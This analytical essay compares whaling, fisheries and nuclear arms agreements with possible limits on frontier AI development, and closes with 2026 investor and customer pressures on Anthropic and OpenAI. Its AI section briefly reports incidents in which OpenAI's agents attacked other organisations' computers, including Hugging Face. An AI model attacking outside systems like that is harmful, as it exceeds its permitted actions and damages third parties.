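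If companies overhunt because they are racing each other, a common rule makes them all richer, and they may welcome it. If they overhunt because they can earn more elsewhere, they will resist even a rule that binds everyone, and only penalties will make them comply. An AI company whose investors expect 10% a year would value a dollar of profit 20 years from now at about 15 cents today, so it might not give up much now for a safer market then.

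### The Soviet fleet's second set of books

The Soviet Union sent its first fleet to the Antarctic in the 1946/47 season. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that Norwegians were aboard for the first two seasons and that the illegal catches began in the third, after they had left. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. They also reported more fin whales than they caught, because fin whales were legal to catch and made the totals look credible.

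Biologists on the ships recorded the true catch. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, made up a second set of figures for the commission, as Science (2009) reported, and the biologists had to sign a promise never to release the true ones. Soviet captains also disguised their ships, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission, believing that whalers were taking too many males, lowered the minimum legal length, which made it legal to kill more females.

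No shareholder gained from the illegal Soviet whaling. The state planning committee set each fleet a production target, and crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting it and 60% for exceeding it by a fifth. The next year's target was often the catch just made, so a good season made the following one harder. In 1966, the fleet *Dalniy Vostok* killed 6,006 whales, 73% of them illegally, and still missed its target. In 1968, it received two telegrams from Moscow at the same time, one condemning the illegal catches and the other suggesting another 12,000 tons of output. The captains briefly avoided nursing females and caught nothing for three days. The inspectors were eventually told to help meet the plan.

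Soviet whaling does not fit neatly into either profit-driven or security-driven conduct. Its planners did not answer to investors, though Soviet sperm oil sold in Europe earned tens of millions of dollars between 1960 and 1972. Nor did they fear that catching fewer whales would leave the country open to attack. The crews responded to bonuses much as a company's staff would, but private whaling companies lacked the state's power to employ the inspectors, classify the records and threaten anyone who talked. A state could use the same powers to hide an AI programme, whatever its reason for having one.

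Other countries had plenty of clues that the Soviet Union was breaking the limits. By the mid-1960s it was keeping four large fleets in the Antarctic to catch 900 units, its 20% share of the 4,500-unit limit. In the 1966/67 season, one of those fleets alone took 1,018. Humpback numbers collapsed off Australia and New Zealand, and the whaling stations there had to close. Holt, who helped assess the stocks for the commission, recalled a Soviet captain advising him not to waste too much time on the Soviet data.

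Nobody formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the whaling limits. The convention required governments to report their own breaches and gave them no way to report anyone else's. Norwegian whalers suspected that the Soviet Union supported strict limits because they held back its competitors and it did not intend to keep them itself. Norway did not say so at the commission because it feared that the Soviet Union, which was already cheating, would leave.

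Norway first proposed putting international observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet Union and others delayed the scheme for 17 years, until 1972. When it began, Soviet fleets carried Japanese observers and Japanese fleets carried Soviet ones. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that some Japanese observers knew about illegal Soviet catches and went along with them, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. A single observer also could not watch the deck 24 hours a day, according to *What's the catch?*. Military rivals might make better inspectors than trading partners, since each would have a reason to expose the other.

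The fraud became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, science adviser to the Russian president, described it to 1,500 scientists at a conference in Texas, according to the US National Marine Fisheries Service. Several biologists had kept the real records. One of them, Dimitri Tormosov, had smuggled nearly 60,000 pages out of his laboratory and hidden them in his potato cellar.

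Japan's whaling companies cheated too. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016) compares the lengths of female sperm whales in one Soviet fleet's true records with those Japan reported from the Southern Hemisphere in the same years, before observers came aboard. Only 153 of the 5,536 females killed by the Soviet fleet had reached the legal minimum length, while Japan claimed that 5,686 of its 5,799 had. The known Japanese fraud is much smaller than the Soviet one, but this does not prove that companies cheat less than states. Researchers know the Soviet total because the government fell and its secret files became public, and nothing similar has happened in Japan.

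### Flags, objections and exits

A shipowner who dislikes a government's rules can register the ship under a flag of convenience, the flag of a country that has little connection with the owner and enforces few rules. In 1955 Japan accused the *Olympic Challenger*, which the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis ran under the flag of Panama, of killing humpbacks outside the permitted days. Panama belonged to the commission, and its delegate replied that Panama's inspectors were competent and trustworthy. The commission responded only by changing the layout of its form for reporting infractions.

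Other ships flew the flags of countries outside the commission, so its limits did not apply to them. The best known was the *Sierra*, which hunted in the Atlantic during the 1970s under several flags, including those of Somalia and Cyprus, and sold its meat to Japan. Activists rammed it off Portugal in 1979, and saboteurs sank it in Lisbon harbour the next year. Foreign registration had put the ship beyond the reach of most governments, but its owners still had to sell the meat. In 1979 Japan barred imports of whale products from countries outside the commission, which closed the main market to such ships.

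States had lawful ways out of the limits that companies lacked. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium and so was never bound by it, which means its return to commercial whaling in 1993 was not a defection. Japan objected too, but a US law threatened its right to fish in American waters, and in 1984 it agreed to withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling within a few years. American boats were already taking over those fishing grounds, so the threat soon lost its force. From 1987 Japan used the whaling convention's exception for scientific research to kill thousands of whales, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme.

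Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019, after giving the required notice, and resumed commercial whaling the next day. This defection was legal. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters. Its exit probably did less harm to whales than the secret Soviet catches, which other members could not take into account when setting limits.

### Taking away the market

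Illegal fishing is a much larger business than whaling ever was. In 2009 David Agnew and colleagues used data from the early 2000s to estimate that illegal and unreported fishing took between 11 and 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion. The wide range shows how hard these catches are to observe. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote a French tuna captain arrested for illegal fishing, who compared the rules to a speed limit: "If I know there are no police, I'm going to speed."

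The Patagonian toothfish, a valuable Southern Ocean species that American restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass, is a more hopeful case. In the late 1990s the illegal catch in Antarctic waters was probably larger than the legal one. Since 2000 the countries that manage these waters have required a document for each catch, which officials check when the fish is landed and again when it crosses a border. A boat without the document can still catch toothfish but can no longer sell them easily in the main markets.

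Catch documents can make illegal fishing unprofitable even if patrols rarely catch anyone, because buyers pay less for fish without them. Suppose a trip costs $1 million, the fish sells for $2 million, and there is a one-in-ten chance of losing a ship worth $3 million. The owner's expected profit is $700,000. If buyers pay only $1.2 million for undocumented fish, the owner instead expects to lose $100,000. The illegal catch did fall to a small fraction of its peak, though naval patrols, blacklists of ships and depleted fishing grounds also contributed.

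Ports offer a similar opportunity, because most fish has to come ashore. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, member governments must close their ports to foreign ships when they have good evidence that the ships are fishing illegally. Boats can avoid this by landing their catch in countries that have not joined, or by transferring it at sea, where it can be mixed with legal catch.

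Satellites can find ships that do not broadcast their position. In 2024 researchers led by the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch reported that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems between 2017 and 2021. Many of them were fishing legally, since not every country requires ships to broadcast. Governments still have to act on what the satellites find. In 2020 Jaeyoon Park and colleagues used satellites to identify about 700 vessels of Chinese origin fishing in North Korean waters in 2018. China had voted in 2017 for United Nations sanctions barring North Korea from selling fishing rights. The images could not show whether the Chinese government had missed these boats or chosen to ignore them.

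### Paying hunters to stop

The fur seal convention of 1911 gave the hunters a reason to want the limit. North Pacific fur seals breed on a few islands, most of them then American or Russian. Canadian and Japanese crews shot them at sea, where they killed many nursing mothers and lost many carcasses. The four countries (Britain signed for Canada) banned hunting at sea and barred imports of skins taken that way. In return, the United States and Russia gave Canada and Japan 15% each of the skins from their islands, so both received skins without sending ships to hunt.

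The herd recovered from perhaps a few hundred thousand seals to well over a million, and the agreement lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941. Stopping the hunt at sea made the herd worth more, so there was enough to pay everyone. The owners of the islands controlled the supply, and the ban on imports made it hard for newcomers to sell skins taken at sea.

Nobody owned the Antarctic whales, so nobody could pay the others to stop hunting them. Something like a side payment did develop after 1962, when Japan bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets to obtain their quotas. Japan's share of the quota rose from 33% to 52% within a few years. The sellers were paid to leave, but the purchases did not protect the whales, because Japan used the quotas. If governments had bought the quotas and cancelled them, the same money would have reduced the catch.

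Rival AI developers could strike a similar bargain by giving a company or country that accepts a limit a share of the leader's revenue. Sealskins made Japan a little richer and posed no danger to the United States, but a leader in AI would hesitate to pay a rival in chips or access to its models. Cash would be safer, though a government that fears for its security may not think any sum is enough.

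## Nuclear arms competition: security, budgets and domestic interests

Governments have built nuclear weapons out of fear of attack, which is the usual explanation, but also to please scientists, generals, contractors and voters. Where these groups drive an arms race, reassuring the rival will not be enough to stop it.

### Three explanations for one bomb

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) set out three explanations. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival threatens it and it cannot rely on an ally to retaliate on its behalf. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of people inside the state, such as atomic scientists, military officers or politicians looking for votes, and a foreign threat gives them an opportunity to push for it. In the norms model, governments build or renounce the bomb because of how they think the choice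 will affect their country's standing.

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, is a good case for comparing security and domestic explanations. The security explanation is that China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so India had to follow. Sagan objects that India's test came ten years after China's. India could have had a bomb by the mid-to-late 1960s, but it started no crash programme and did not consistently seek a guarantee from another nuclear power.

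Indian officials spent much of that decade arguing over whether to build a bomb. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his estimate left out the cost of the reactors. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, thought a bomb too expensive but agreed to a secret project to prepare a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Bhabha's successor stopped the project. After he died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb took their case to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi.

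Gandhi decided on the nuclear test with a few advisers and scientists. Her defence minister learned of it ten days beforehand, and her foreign minister 48 hours beforehand. Her popularity had collapsed during a recession and widespread riots, and in the month after the test it rose by a third. In memoirs quoted by The Wire, Raja Ramanna, who directed India's main nuclear research centre, wrote that two of her closest advisers opposed the test because they feared the economy could not withstand the consequences. By his account, she overrode them because India "required such a demonstration".

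Archival evidence has since strengthened Sagan's case. *The Imagined Arsenal* (Joshi, 2015) found that a high-level Indian defence committee reported in May 1973 that Pakistan, with Chinese support, was the main threat. Indian planners did not expect China to invade or think it likely to use nuclear weapons against them. India also did not develop a missile or bomber to carry the device. After the test, the defence ministry denied that India had a nuclear deterrent, while the finance ministry, which had an interest in treating the deterrent as already paid for, argued that it did.

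Joshi had no records of Gandhi's own thinking, however, and other papers suggest more concern about China. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* describes documents in which Indian strategists worried about China's repeated tests from 1964 onwards. The Diplomat's *India and the NPT After 50 Years* uses security to explain why India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, domestic politics to explain when it tested, and prestige to explain how it defended the test. This combination fits the evidence better than any one explanation. The threat from China led India to keep the option of a bomb open, and Gandhi's political troubles probably influenced when she used it.

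Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that domestic politics and norms cannot replace the security explanation because security concerns shape them too. Sagan conceded that security best explains the largest number of programmes, including the American, Soviet, Chinese, Israeli and Pakistani ones. There is stronger evidence that domestic interests influence how many weapons, and what kinds, a country builds once it has the bomb.

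### A gap that did not exist

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap". In early 1960 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles ready to launch by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the charge that the government had let the country fall behind. By September 1961, after seeing photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four.

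The armed services' estimates of Soviet strength had matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, gave the highest estimates, and the Navy gave some of the lowest. The fear was also real, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and nobody in Washington could check before the satellites. But fear of a Soviet lead cannot explain why the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the gap had disappeared. The Soviet Union then built more ICBMs than the United States had.

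The political scientist James Kurth offered one reason for weapons purchases in *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973). When a large aerospace production line was about to run out of work, he observed, the US government usually gave the company a new contract for a weapon that resembled the old one. Lockheed went from the Polaris submarine missile to the Poseidon, and Boeing from one version of the Minuteman to the next. General Dynamics replaced the B-58 bomber with the F-111 at its plant in Fort Worth. Kurth called this pattern the follow-on imperative.

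The pattern could also arise without contractors' influence, since a navy with ageing missiles would want better ones and would probably buy them from the company that made the last set. Spending after the threat shrank is a better test of that influence. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, US spending on new weapons fell by roughly two thirds after inflation, although the contractors wanted the work as much as ever. They could influence who got the money, but they could not keep spending up once the Soviet Union had gone.

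Soviet weapons designers competed for work even though they had no shareholders. In the late 1960s Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel, who ran rival design bureaus, argued bitterly over whose missile the country should build next. Colleagues called the dispute a "little civil war", and the leadership settled it by building both missiles.

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista compared how the United States and the Soviet Union developed new weapons, including small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. In the United States, the idea for a weapon usually came from scientists and officers, who found allies in the armed forces and industry and then looked for a threat that would persuade Congress to pay for it. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control stifled such initiatives, and the leaders usually started a major new programme in response to an American one.

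If Evangelista is right, a limit on American weapons has to survive pressure from many people who want to sell weapons. A small group of Soviet leaders could accept a limit without facing such pressure, or order their officials to break it in secret.

### The missile in the silo

The Minuteman III entered service in 1970, and about 400 still stand in silos in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. The Air Force plans to replace them with a new missile, the Sentinel. In 2020 it gave Northrop Grumman a $13.3 billion development contract after Boeing, the only other competitor, dropped out. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated the cost of the whole programme at $141 billion, 81% more than it had expected in 2020. The law required the Pentagon to cancel the programme unless it certified that the missile was essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do,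 and it certified both.

William Hartung of the Center for International Policy, a think tank critical of the Sentinel missile, reported in 2021 that eleven of its contractors had spent more than $119 million on lobbying in 2019 and 2020. This total covers all of the companies' lobbying, so it is weak evidence of how hard they lobbied for the Sentinel. But it is under 1% of the first Sentinel contract, so lobbying costs little compared with what a company can win.

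Senators from the states with missile bases and from Utah, where much of the engineering takes place, have formed an ICBM coalition. When the Pentagon was deciding in 2014 how to meet the limits of the New START treaty with Russia, Congress barred it from paying for the environmental study it needed before closing silos. The Air Force took the missiles out of 50 silos to comply with the treaty, but the coalition made sure that it kept the empty silos in working order so that it could put the missiles back. Congress has since repeatedly forbidden the Pentagon to go below 400 deployed missiles.

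Supporters of the Sentinel missile also have a security argument. China has built more than 300 new missile silos in recent years, and an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy America's silos. Critics reply that submarines are much harder to find and can deter an attack on their own. A senator from North Dakota can sincerely believe the security argument and also know how many jobs the state's missile base provides, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive is stronger.

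### Treaties that cost contractors work

Agreements have also stopped weapons that contractors and generals wanted. In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences. If he gave in, he warned, the Soviet Union would have to respond, and both countries would spend enormous sums for little extra security. An agreement would give Johnson a reason to refuse the pressure at home. In *No Losers*, Perkovich credits the letter with starting the talks that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

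His successor, Richard Nixon, wanted a missile defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the Pentagon proposed 12 sites in 1969, and how the first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon. They then supported a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to the number of sites Congress would allow the United States. When it later seemed that Congress might fund four American sites, they asked for four to the Soviet Union's one. The treaty allowed two each, and the two governments later cut this to one each. The United States finished its only site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to close it.

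The contractors lost most of a 12-site programme, but others gained. Perkovich says that American military leaders usually want money for other weapons in return for supporting a treaty. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, complained that the Nixon administration was using the talks to push Congress into spending more on arms. Laird wanted a new missile submarine and a new bomber. Industry as a whole may therefore have lost little, which would help to explain why it did not block the treaty. Governments could buy support for a cap on AI training in the same way, for instance by giving companies contracts for work that the cap allows, but the companies might use that work to prepare for the end of the cap.

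The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 began as a proposal that its author did not expect the Soviet Union to accept. Perkovich reports that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official opposed to most arms control, persuaded President Ronald Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Offering a treaty helped the hawkish administration win money for new weapons. Six years later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the American manufacturers of the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile lost their product lines. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

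START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. As the Soviet Union fell apart, President George H. W. Bush made further cuts without waiting for a treaty. He cancelled two mobile missile programmes, and in January 1992 he stopped production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft instead of the planned 75, a heavy loss for its manufacturer, Northrop. These cuts followed the decline of Soviet forces and went against the manufacturers' interests.

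Governments, not companies, broke these treaties. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, which it later gave up, and Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and later the nuclear deal with Iran, while the other side was complying. Perkovich suggests that governments without opposition parties or a free press may find cheating less risky. Cheating and withdrawal are both defections, but Russia could see an American withdrawal coming and prepare for it.

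### When business interests favour restraint

Economic interests can also work against a nuclear programme. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), Etel Solingen found that governments whose political survival depended on foreign trade and investment tended to give up their nuclear ambitions, while those that relied on protected industries and state enterprises were more likely to pursue them. She later extended the argument to East Asia and the Middle East.

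Argentina and Brazil are her best-known cases. Argentina lost the Falklands War to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, which by Sagan's account should have strengthened its nuclear ambitions. Instead, both countries wound down their nuclear programmes over the following years, under civilian governments backed by banks and exporters. These groups wanted access to foreign markets, while the programmes mainly served the military and the atomic agencies.

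Solingen's argument is harder to test in South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on exports but also on American protection. The United States pressed both to stop their nuclear programmes, so they might have stopped regardless of what their exporters wanted. India opened its economy in 1991 but still tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. A government that feels safe may also find it easier to open its economy and to do without the bomb, in which case trade would not be the cause of its restraint. But trade does give outsiders leverage. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory, and Sagan thinks the threat of economic isolation and the offer of aid were critical.

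The banks and exporters who opposed a nuclear programme did not make money from selling bombs. Companies that build advanced AI would lose revenue if governments restricted it, so their interests are closer to those of the atomic agencies. The businesses most like Solingen's exporters would be those that use AI and sell other things abroad, provided that they would lose access to foreign markets if a limit were broken.

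### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, signed it and then expanded the programme it had promised to end. From 1973 much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, later wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole Soviet programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. By his account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of being ordered to.

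Nobody bought the Soviet Union's biological weapons, so profit cannot explain the programme. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that it continued in secret. Sagan's domestic politics model also applies. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, wanted money for molecular biology, in which his country had fallen far behind, and won it by telling the military and the party leaders that it could produce weapons. The leadership could have refused him, and probably agreed because it feared the United States.

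The convention did not provide for inspections. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force.

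Under Fearon's formula, a response that comes after 14 years does little to deter cheating. In the invented example used earlier, complying is worth 0.5 a year, a state that cheats loses 0.5 a year once the other side responds, and the state discounts the future at 10%. It would keep the agreement only if cheating was worth less than about 0.83 a year before the response, so even a modest advantage over complying would be enough to tempt it.

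The punishment was also light. The American and British governments complained only in private because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was agreeing to arms cuts and German reunification. Norway had similarly kept quiet about Soviet whaling to keep the Soviet Union inside an agreement. Western experts visited four sites in January 1991, and the next year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme and ordered it to stop. The United States later paid to dismantle the plant at Stepnogorsk. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US government says that Russia still has an offensive programme.

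Private companies could have made germ weapons only if a government had paid them, because there was no commercial market for anthrax. Removing the security motive therefore removes nearly all of the demand. Advanced AI models have paying customers, so companies would still want to build them even if their government stopped fearing its rival.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's bases, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty while promising to respect the numerical limits, and the United States then withheld its data. Russia's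 suspension was a partial defection, but the expiry was not a defection because it released both sides at once.

In February 2026 the United States and Russia reportedly made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Those six months ended in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

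Each government explains the delay differently. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported that Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that Russia says it had no reply. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the United States and said it wanted to be free to expand its forces. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that includes China, whose arsenal is growing. China says it is too early to join because it has far fewer weapons. Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons too. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

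The American demand could reflect a real fear of facing two large nuclear rivals at once. But Perkovich, writing before the treaty expired, thought recent US administrations had often proposed terms they knew China would reject, because appearing to seek an agreement helped them win money for new weapons. Both motives lead to the same policy, so the demand alone is not enough to tell them apart. An American offer to keep the old limits with Russia during talks with China would be better evidence that Washington wanted a limit.

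Trump said on 19 October that he was willing to discuss nuclear reductions with Putin and Xi. In August NBC had reported that the Pentagon was working on a strategy that would give short-range nuclear weapons a larger role, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026). In November the three leaders declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought. Their declaration repeats a 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev and does not limit the number of weapons. The United States and Russia both keep warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles without a new missile contract, and neither country now has inspectors at the other's bases to count the warheads.

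## How investors, customers and staff push AI companies

The companies that made the missiles banned by the INF Treaty depended on government orders, so the government could end the work by signing. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, depend on investors, millions of customers, and researchers who can leave for a rival. Any of these groups could push a company towards caution, but in 2026 investors and customers mostly rewarded speed, and the clearest cases of restraint followed accidents inside the companies.

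### Sales that have to keep growing

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites the company's amended prospectus, which lists third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. The prospectus also lists about $895 billion of committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A year of sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $68 billion, so sales would have to keep growing to cover even the first year's commitments.

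A pause in training would not release an AI company from its contracts for computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes contracts under which Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month from December. If Anthropic stopped training for three months and left those computers idle, it would still owe about $9.3 billion. It could use them to serve customers or for safety research, so the real loss would be smaller. Lost growth would probably cost more. If sales grew by another 47% next quarter, they would reach about $25 billion. A pause that kept them flat would cost about $8 billion in sales that quarter, and the company might stay a quarter behind afterwards.

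Anthropic could nevertheless afford a pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more. Together, these would cover more than three years of commitments at the first year's rate. OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan.

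Many of the investors also sell to the companies they invest in. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement alongside its stock market listing, and all six make chips or rent out computing power. Amazon holds a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. A chip seller profits from the race whoever wins, and would lose sales if every developer slowed down. A rule binding all developers could therefore suit them and still hurt some of their largest shareholders.

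Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June and had planned to go public in 2026, but now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. It has also had trouble raising money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

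### Do markets punish safety failures?

OpenAI was already considering delaying its stock market listing in June because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. That was before the worst of the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' computers. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, linked the delay to safety fears, and Altman called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Investors who spoke to the Financial Times compared OpenAI's finances with Anthropic's. In the most recent quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, and Anthropic lost $567 million.

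Customers did not punish OpenAI for the attacks either. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which included the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Growth stopped in October and November, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that this was largely because its new model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut. If OpenAI's safety work in September left it with a weaker product, customers may have punished the restraint, but the sources did not explain why the model disappointed.

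Anthropic's share price is no clearer as evidence. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company sold its shares at $83 and that they closed at just over $97 on the first day, even though US indexes hit seven-month lows. On 24 November they closed below $83. *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (Teleborsa, 2026) mentioned growing questions about AI safety alongside a general sell-off in technology shares. *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of a CBS News story, listed other worries from the same weeks, including the debt behind new data centres and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By December the shares had climbed to 45% above the offer price. Such swings are common, and the bank Truist found that more than half of 32 of the biggest listings fell by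 at least 50% at some point in their first year.

CBS also mentioned investors' fear that Democrats would crack down on the AI boom after the midterm elections. If investors sell AI shares when regulation becomes more likely, a company loses market value because of a limit on its business, whether or not the limit makes it safer. Investors do sell shares in a company that appears to be losing the race. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, roughly 8%, in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Microsoft had launched a rival product the day before.

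Anthropic's known safety failures all happened before it was listed, so no one can yet measure how its shares react to one. Anthropic warned investors about risks in 93 pages of its prospectus, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and still sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies listings, told CBS that companies routinely disclose long lists of risks. David Hsu, another professor CBS interviewed, thought it mattered to society as well as shareholders when a company asked investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might lag behind. Investors can lose only what they paid for their shares, and other people would bear the rest of the damage from a catastrophe.

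A few large customers could demand more of an AI company than the public can. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. But both also develop AI themselves, and they could want a supplier that is both safer and faster. Anthropic does have a commercial reason to test carefully, since it might have to withdraw or retrain a faulty model "at significant expense", as it warns in its prospectus.

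In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from their corporate policies. A blanket exclusion applies equally to careful and careless developers, so it gives neither a reason to change. Lower premiums for audited models would give them a reason, and courts may eventually provide another. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

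### A pledge withdrawn

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. According to the commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.0 of the policy provides for regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a safety roadmap whose goals Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

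This is good evidence about company motives, although it was not a defection, since there was no agreement to break. A developer known for caution decided it could not promise to stop alone and made its restraint depend on how close its competitors were.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that money drove the change. Its evidence is that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month, and that each earlier weakening of the policy also came at a higher valuation. But the valuation rose throughout, so a change at any time would have fit the pattern. The company's stated concern about losing ground to rivals explains the new wording better, although investors would share that concern.

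SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, had already lowered Anthropic's score without visible harm to the company. It cut the score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, after Anthropic replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 in October 2025. SaferAI grades the quality of a company's policy, not whether the company follows it.

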